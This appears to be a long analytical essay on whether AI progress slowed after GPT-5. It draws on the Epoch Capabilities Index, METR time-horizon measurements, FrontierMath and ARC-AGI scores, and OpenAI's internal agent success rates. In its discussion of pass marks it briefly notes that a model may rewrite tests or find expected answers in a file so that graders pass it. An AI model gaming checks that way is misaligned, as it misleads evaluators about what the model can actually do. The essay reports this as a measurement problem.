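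The best score rose from about 150 to 162.5 in the ten months after GPT-5, when progress had supposedly stalled. That is faster than the average rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch finds that the best models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the record would have reached only about 155 by June 2026. Even the bottom of the interval for Claude Fable 5 is above 159.

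The same data give some support to the late-2024 reports about pretraining. OpenAI released its large Orion model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its ECI score of 137.6 is the highest in Epoch's non-reasoning group, but o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored five points higher. That fits Sutskever's view of pretraining, but reasoning models more than made up for the shortfall.

Epoch AI puts the rate for reasoning models at 14 points a year. Its earlier analysis divided the data by date instead and found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. That analysis relied partly on scores from before 2023, which Epoch considers very uncertain. Progress doesn't look perfectly smooth over short periods. No model that Epoch scored between mid-June and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, and by then the record was 2 points below the trend, or less than two months of progress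 at the usual rate. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, then set a new record, as MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reported. Epoch's trend reaches about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that month, but the scores it gives come from the companies themselves.

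Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, and two indexes that Epoch built, one from mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each one predicted the following six months, then repeated the test, adding one release at a time. On every measure except the WeirdML index, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a precise rate.

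WeirdML showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on such conditions. An acceleration would also be hard to detect, because there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models. However, the three measures that did speed up draw heavily on verifiable tasks in mathematics and programming, and Epoch accepts that progress elsewhere may not have sped up.

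### Harder tests, new problems and new harnesses

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. In October 2025, Yoshua Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead or write the International AI Safety Report, wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 10% to about 25% that year. On Tier 4, the hardest problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5, which came out in April, reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June.

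The scores for Claude Fable 5 come from v2, a corrected version of the problem set. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so correcting the key can raise scores without any progress in AI. Some of the rise since 2025 may therefore not come from better models. The corrections don't affect the 13-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, because Epoch tested both models in the same way. At 88%, Tier 4 is close to saturation.

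ARC-AGI scores are hard to compare for a different reason. Marcus had compared GPT-5 with Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, so its scores can't be compared with ARC-AGI-2 scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, recorded a best score of 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. MindStudio reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

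A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, records what has happened and carries out the model's moves. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, and the higher one from a harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. Both scores are for the same model, so the 37-point gap comes from the software around it. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing GPT-6 Astra with earlier models, and it is still a very large improvement in half a year.

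Test conditions can matter as much on older benchmarks. Rovatsos reported 42% for GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025, yet Bengio and colleagues gave only about 25% for the leading systems two months later. Probably only the higher score was achieved with tools. TecAdmin quotes Anthropic's own figure of 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. It is therefore fairer to compare that figure with 42% than with 25%, and the gain would still be large.

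In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. Later that month, Mowshowitz treated the hypothesis as proved in *AI #196*. He reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof is right, it is much stronger evidence of continued progress than any benchmark score. But it belongs to the same narrow class of tasks, those whose results a machine can check.

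Intelligence and usefulness don't always rise together. In December, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

### The swing in expert opinion

During this period, expert opinion moved much more erratically than the index. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast recorded in January 2026, describes the swing. After o1 and o3, short forecasts spread through the industry. Altman said OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. Opinion reversed in the second half of 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected arrival of AGI moved over the year from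 July 2031 to November 2033.

Wiblin traces much of this to a failed hope in the industry that training models to reason about mathematics and code would also improve their performance on messier tasks, as earlier training to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. Reasoning models did become much better at mathematics and code, but they still could not organise an event or reliably book a flight. By January 2026 Anthropic's newer agents were improving at such work, which Wiblin attributes to training on those specific tasks.

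There were other reasons to expect slower progress. Analysts concluded that part of the gain had come from giving models more time to think, which costs too much to keep increasing at the same rate. Models did not learn on the job as a new employee does, and workplaces had changed less than demonstrations suggested they would. The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasting model to account for each improvement in AI making the next one harder to find, which pushed its forecast back by one to two years.

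These people had moved their expected date for AGI by a couple of years, but none had concluded that progress had stopped. Wiblin thought the popular claim that AI had hit a wall was "completely misguided". He cited the ECI and a study of forecasts from early 2025, in which people who expected AGI soon had been about right on average about benchmark scores but had underestimated revenue. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion.

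The swing in expert opinion doesn't support the plateau argument, because the experts still thought AI was improving quickly. The enthusiasm of early 2025 is also poor evidence that AGI is close. The forecasters were right about the benchmarks but changed their minds about AGI because they had expected the gains in mathematics and code to spread further than they did.

### From continued progress to AGI within a few years

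Mowshowitz thought Krishnan was reasonable to dismiss imminent AGI if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not if it meant within a few years. He compared the officials to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great war is rising, sees no war by 1911, and concludes that the danger has passed.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that some sceptics themselves expected AGI fairly soon. Marcus had put it 8 to 15 years away, which Mowshowitz considered soon enough to justify a major effort to prepare. But he also doubted some shorter forecasts. Amodei had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Mowshowitz called that definitively false. Anthropic expected powerful AI by the end of 2026, and he would have been very surprised to see it by then.

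Alexander makes the boldest inference from past progress. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to superintelligence, since every system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that he needed nothing more precise. He recalled that Marcus had once found that language models failed to add one trophy to two, and that Pinker had doubted in 2023 that the models would improve exponentially. Later models solved such problems easily. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says "we have no compelling argument for placing the asymptote at any particular point", including just below human ability.

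To show that the gains are general, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores across benchmarks as different as grammar and software engineering. This is good evidence that abilities have risen together, but weaker evidence that improving one will improve the rest, because companies have been adding data, computation and training for many skills at once. In the disappointment of 2025, the gains spread less than people expected.

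His point that nobody knows where progress will level off also means nobody can rule out that it will do so soon. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, but this can't settle the question, because Hanson's bell-curve model, which City Journal used to predict a slowdown, also has progress following a nearly straight line around the middle of the curve.

Bengio and colleagues thought capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau, because the recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs and developers would presumably find more such techniques. Wiblin describes a similar pattern, in which returns to each input eventually diminished and companies then found another to increase. They began with pretraining, then turned to training on human feedback, and then to reasoning. He calls whether they will do this again the fundamental unknown. This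 record makes it unreasonable to rule out AGI within a few years, but it doesn't make any particular date likely. The forecasters who follow the evidence most closely moved their own dates by more than two years within a single year.

### From AGI within a few years to catastrophe

Lovely fears that a long series of model releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, will end with a model that can guide someone through every step of starting a pandemic. In August 2025, OpenAI released a model that anyone could download. It tested whether the model could help people make biological weapons, and concluded that it might help slightly more than other downloadable models. Nobody can take back a downloadable model after its release. The frequent, small improvements that made GPT-5 look unimpressive could therefore also make a dangerous threshold easier to miss.

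That is a reason to measure dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on how impressive a new product seems. But the argument assumes that models will reach the threshold, that someone will want to use them this way, and that other obstacles won't stop that person. A 12-point rise on the ECI can't establish any of this. The index combines general tests, and its scores can't show whether a beginner could grow a pathogen or a power company's defences would hold.

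Pinker and Alexander agree about more of the evidence than their tone suggests. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents seriously and wants independent oversight. But he thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction because they confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Alexander put the probability of extinction at 20%, which is very high for such an outcome but still makes it less likely than not. They disagree mainly about what highly capable systems would try to do and whether people could control them, and more benchmark results wouldn't resolve that.

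## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

A 12-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who doesn't follow the index. METR uses a more familiar unit, hours of skilled human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's chart of these horizons has become central to arguments about how soon very capable AI might arrive. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project ranks the chart above every other benchmark as evidence on that question, but he thinks we can learn almost nothing from it.

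A two-hour horizon describes performance on tasks like the ones METR uses, which are mostly self-contained software problems, so it doesn't mean that the model can take over any two hours of someone's job. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would.

### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They combined 66 short tasks of their own with HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks, and RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems that each take a person about a working day.

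METR starts by paying people with relevant expertise to do the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates the length. It then gives the same tasks to a model running as an agent, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

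$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software fits h and b to the model's record of passes and fails. The formula uses logarithms to base 2, so each doubling of length is an equal step in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

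For example, METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so b is 1.39 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41. This means each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the formula gives the model about a 43% chance of completing it.

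A model with a horizon of just under five hours becomes gradually less likely to succeed as tasks get longer, both below and above that length, with no abrupt drop at five hours. It already fails one in five tasks at 27 minutes.

GPT-5's curve was steeper than Claude Opus 4.5's. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's figures for GPT-5 on the day they came out as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures make b about 0.56 and give GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. The two curves cross at about 20 minutes, so on shorter tasks the formula gives GPT-5 a higher chance of success than Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model with twice the 50% horizon.

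Claude Opus 4.5 may really have been worse at short tasks, but its uneven results on long ones more likely explain its short horizon at 80% success. *How to game the METR plot* reports that the model did well on RE-Bench problems of eight hours or more but had low accuracy on tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve can't dip and then rise again, so these results flatten it, which lengthens the horizon at 50% success and shortens the one at 80%. The post attributes the success on the longest tasks to luck or overfitting (training that suits a model to particular test problems without making it better in general). Either way, a few tasks strongly influenced a figure that people quoted to the minute.

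### No slowdown between GPT-4 and GPT-5

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. To find a doubling time from two models, one divides the months between their releases by the number of doublings:

$$T = \frac{\text{months}}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

Lovely's comparison of GPT-5 with its predecessors is easier to judge in doublings. In METR's original figures, the horizon was 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled 5.1 times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or once every 6.7 months, and 4.8 times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or once every 6.1 months.

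GPT-5's time horizon was a quarter longer than the 110 minutes METR had estimated for Grok 4, which was released a month earlier. That is more than a month of growth at either rate, since a doubling every seven months adds about 10% a month and a doubling every three and a half months adds about 22%. But a gap this small is well within METR's margin of error.

METR has since revised the figures. It introduced a new version of the task suite in January 2026 and has adjusted some estimates again since. The last column of the table comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which rounds the numbers.

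| Model | Release | First 50% horizon | As of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not re-measured |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 12 hours |

The revised figures make GPT-5 look better relative to GPT-4, with task length doubling every 5.3 months. METR (2026) did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so any trend going back to 2019 combines old and new measurements. On that combined trend, task length still doubles every 196 days, or a little over six months, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. Models released since 2024, taken alone, improved about twice as fast.

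A more serious problem is that Lovely's comparison assumes all doublings are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that it does over most of the range, but that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Once a model can do two-minute tasks, it is close to doing half-hour ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

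More than half of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fall in that easy stretch. Without it, the remaining doublings took about 9 months each from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 11 to 13 months each from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Leaving it out entirely exaggerates Fithian's point, because the stretch isn't perfectly flat. This comparison is probably the best statistical support for Newport's impression that the later gains were smaller. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth since GPT-5, because all of that growth has been above 30 minutes.

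The exponential shape of METR's chart also doesn't prove on its own that progress is speeding up. *How to game the METR plot* points out that models' plain accuracy on HCAST is enough to predict the exponential trend in horizons. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of tasks in each doubling of length, from one minute up to 17 hours. That is ten doublings, so each time a model's horizon doubles, it solves roughly another tenth of the tasks. A score that rises by the same number of percentage points every few months will therefore appear on METR's chart as exponential growth, though the gains are equally real on either measure.

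### The pass mark

Marcus objected to the 50% bar partly in response to people who said that Claude Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of METR's tasks. He wrote that there was still plenty of room for improvement if one required 80% success, and more at 95%. He saw reliability as the main weakness of current AI, and a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at nearly the same rate. The original estimates were 2 seconds for GPT-3, 1 minute for GPT-4 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, so the horizon doubled every 6.9 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Marcus's objection is therefore a good one against claims about what models can do unsupervised, but it does little to undermine the claim that they are improving.

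The 50% and 80% horizons can grow at different rates for a while. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an 80% horizon of 63 minutes on the newer tasks. Progress on the 80% horizon has also fallen short of some very fast forecasts. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the steepest curve associated with *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, about nine times what Claude Opus 4.5 reached that November.

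Nobody can use the existing tasks to measure time horizons at much higher success rates. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Extending the fitted curve gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of about two minutes, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, which already fitted this model badly.

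The success rate that matters depends on how bad a failure would be. An accountant who gets every second tax return wrong is useless, but someone who can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked may be content with a success rate of 50% or much less.

Automatic marking can also pass a model that hasn't done the task. The model might rewrite the tests or find the expected answer in a file. Evaluators can read the logs and fail such attempts, but any cheating they miss makes the estimated horizon too long. The problem probably grows with longer tasks, since evaluators have more to read and can more easily miss a shortcut.

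### The shortage of long tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models usually failed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less. The Decoder complained that there were only 14 samples. This presumably refers to the tasks near the limit of the best models, since the whole suite included 66 short tasks.

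Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate of 12 hours was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee thought it had done much to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But he concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical accident. David Rein of METR agreed about the uncertainty: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of problems, and Mythos was already at about that level in May.

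The human times are also uncertain. Witkin objects that METR timed a very small, unrepresentative group drawn from its staff's own peers, and that it was less open about this than about its other limitations. METR also treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may rest on a handful of attempts, or on an estimate where everyone failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much this uncertainty matters by carrying it through to the final results.

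Individual horizon estimates depend heavily on the human times used to measure task length. If METR's experts were, as a group, faster or slower than other experts by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too short or too long by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the times of people who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that half of those who try it fail.

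The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because the formula for T divides one horizon by the other. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, both horizons are too, and the factor cancels. The trend changes only if that factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that stronger experts may have done the harder tasks, but he couldn't test this without more data from METR. If they did, their faster times would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and the chart would understate progress. Overestimating the times for the longest tasks would make the chart overstate it.

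### METR's update of November 2026

METR addressed the shortage on 20 November 2026 by publishing results from an extended suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and more open-ended tasks.

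The horizon was still growing exponentially on tasks that a machine can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

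A rough calculation gives almost the same result. Task length rose from a revised 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 3.7 doublings in 13 months, or one every three and a half months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement may be partly due to chance.

The human times are again the weak point, because timing enough experts on tasks that last a week or more is slow and expensive, and the lengths of the new tasks are at least partly estimates. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 but the times for shorter ones are right, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be about 17 hours instead of 40. The doubling time since GPT-5 would then be about five months, still shorter than in the original trend. The progress since GPT-5 would disappear entirely only if METR had overestimated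 the lengths of the long tasks by a factor of thirteen.

This is strong evidence that progress did not stall in the year after critics said it had, at least on software tasks with checkable results. It is much weaker support for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that, within five years of 2025, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, provided their results carried over to real work. A working month is about two doublings from 40 hours, so the horizon would reach it in the spring of 2027 at the current rate. But METR has always had trouble measuring horizons near the top of its range, and even two more doublings would extend the trend past the task lengths that people have carefully timed.

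### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested models on tasks that a program can't score, choosing ones relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result relies on the judgment of professional evaluation designers, who may be hard to please. How badly it reflects on the models depends on how often the same staff would reject a human researcher's proposal. Even so, it is a striking failure for systems that can complete a week of programming. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how the measurement could mislead, and no test suite can reward a model for getting that right.

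The contrast fits with how reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers, since it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and said much more work was needed.

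METR had already listed many of the limits of its original tasks. The tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other people or AI systems to negotiate or compete with. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Witkin credits METR for acknowledging these limits but concludes that we can learn almost nothing from its results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten human existence.

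He is right that a software benchmark can't settle either question. But the time horizon measures something real, because the trend has held up through two changes of task suite and at least one hostile statistical analysis. The benchmark's narrowness also matters less for catastrophic risk than for employment, because cyberattacks and AI research both consist largely of software work. A model that can't follow the plot of a film, Marcus's example of a two-hour task, could still be dangerous in either area. For AI research, the failure on judgment is a more important limit than the benchmark's narrowness.

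Other researchers have proposed ways to measure the missing kinds of work. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that suites such as HCAST contain too few tasks that are hard to grade, and so may overstate what models can do on long projects. It suggests that engineers save a copy of a project before starting a piece of work, then have an agent attempt the same work and grade the result. They can grade it quickly because they have just solved the same problem. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* questions the use of human time to measure difficulty, because it probably doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for AI and is increasingly difficult to measure. It recommends tracking several properties of each task, including the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to complete it.

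Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that companies' data on their own employees' work show much shorter horizons than METR's chart, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put its agents' success rate in October at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far short of completing half of all week-long tasks.

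## Performance on real work and on work that is hard to check

On METR's tests, the best models complete about half of the tasks that take a person a working week. Inside OpenAI, agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The strongest sceptical argument left in late 2026 is based on this gap. People who make it accept that AI has improved a great deal, but they think tests overstate how well AI systems do ordinary work, because a test can include only work that somebody can define in advance and grade afterwards.

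This is a better argument than the claim that progress stalled. If it is right, AI will still be improving, but people who extend a benchmark trend will forecast very capable AI too early.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a checker rewards. For a bug fix, the checker is usually a set of tests, which pass if the bug is gone, even if the new code duplicates a function elsewhere in the project or no other programmer can follow it. A model that trains on many such problems will become very good at passing tests, but it will get better at writing code that colleagues want to keep only to the extent that both tasks require the same skills.

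Most benchmarks have the same limitation, since their designers also need tasks that a program can score. Companies therefore train and test models on the same kind of work. Lee says this leaves out workplace tasks that depend on other tasks and people, work that nobody has defined yet, goals that change halfway through, and results that colleagues may disagree about. Marcus adds that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years, so testing models on jobs that take a day or two makes them look more capable than they are.

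More realistic tasks only partly solve the problem. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from a wide range of real jobs, and hundreds of experts helped to build it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) still calls predicting automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed, and compares the practice to searching under a streetlight. GDPval gives the model a finished brief with any files attached, but in many jobs writing the brief is a large part of the work.

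OpenAI found a gap of this kind within a single benchmark, FrontierScience. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 77% on olympiad-style science questions and 25% on questions that resemble real research. But the research questions may simply be harder, so the gap is weak evidence that checkability affects performance.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points to some evidence in METR's original paper that messiness delays progress without slowing it. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and models did worse on the messier ones but improved at about the same rate as on the clean ones. None of the tasks was as messy as original research, though, so the evidence covers a limited range.

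### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's internal figures are valuable because they come from work that researchers needed coding agents to do, rather than from tasks designed as a test. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify past sessions as successes or failures, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

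So the task lengths are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also probably removes some of the work that is hardest to check, so even this record of real work leans towards tasks that are easier to check. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

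In November the company published a longer series, this time for tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learned what agents do well and stopped asking for the rest, success would rise without any improvement in the models. But the figures would understate the improvement if growing trust led researchers to delegate harder work. According to the September report, researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which slightly favours the second possibility.

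The averages also combine very different rates for different kinds of work. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI, and the other two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
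| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These rates show that agents don't always do well on work a machine can check. Code that runs finished models has the lowest rate in the table, even though it is fairly easy to test whether it produces the right output fast enough. This may be because the code has to fit into a large, unusual system that the agent doesn't know. Some kinds of task may also be longer than others, which would explain part of the spread.

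TechRadar says AI work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. Even so, Infobae reports that in one internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses the same company's data to reach a much bleaker estimate. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

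Naam compares these figures with estimates based on METR's benchmark. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with roughly every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so he estimates newer models' horizons from their index scores. This gives nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure. The figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

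OpenAI's headline numbers are enough to show why the choice of success rate changes the results so much. The calculation assumes that success falls with task length along the same kind of curve that METR uses, and that each group of tasks has a typical length, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer. In March the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length cut them by only 37%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. To raise the October odds from 0.85 to 4, the task length has to be halved 3.4 times, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way.

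| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Both rows come from the same four percentages, but an optimist can cite the top row, which shows nearly the same speed as METR's latest results, and a sceptic can cite the bottom row, which shows very little progress. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so the length at which they are reliable barely changed.

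The bottom row is the least secure, because 16 minutes is far below the two-hour tasks the calculation starts from. It matches Naam's figure, but partly by chance, since his includes an adjustment and this one doesn't. He raised OpenAI's success rates because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and their tools sometimes break. The adjustment is reasonable, and it greatly changes the results at 80%. If one request in ten was impossible in both months, excluding those requests raises success in October to 51% and 39%, and the 80% horizon goes from 16 minutes to 26. The doubling time at 80% falls from 19 months to about nine.

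Naam says his overall conclusions hardly depend on the size of the adjustment. That seems right for the level of ability, because 26 minutes is still far less than nine hours, but it is much less clear for the rate of progress, at least on these four numbers.

The 33-fold gap may also partly reflect a difference in how task length is measured. METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the company's code, a task they count as 16 minutes could count as up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. Naam correctly replies that the gaps are far more than tenfold, but dividing them by ten would leave factors of only 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. Naam also acknowledges that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project had warned that real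 tasks might turn out harder than the benchmark suggested.

An 80% success threshold may also be unfair when the request is vague. A new colleague given the same one-line message would often reply with a question, which might also count as a failure if the work has to be done without help. A human success rate on the same requests would make the 16-minute figure much easier to interpret.

The writer Richard Hanania sided with Naam in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, which answers a critic who had argued that the trends in METR's horizons, the Epoch index and RE-Bench imply very short timelines. Naam's work is a good reply to that inference because it shows that agents with a benchmark horizon of many hours can still be unreliable on half-hour tasks. It does little to rebut the weaker claim that agents are improving, since success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven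 months in Naam's own source.

### Trials with programmers and freelance work

All of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and at least some of them are based on grading by an AI system. Researchers outside these companies have tested whether AI helps people finish real work and found less favorable results, though mostly with older models.

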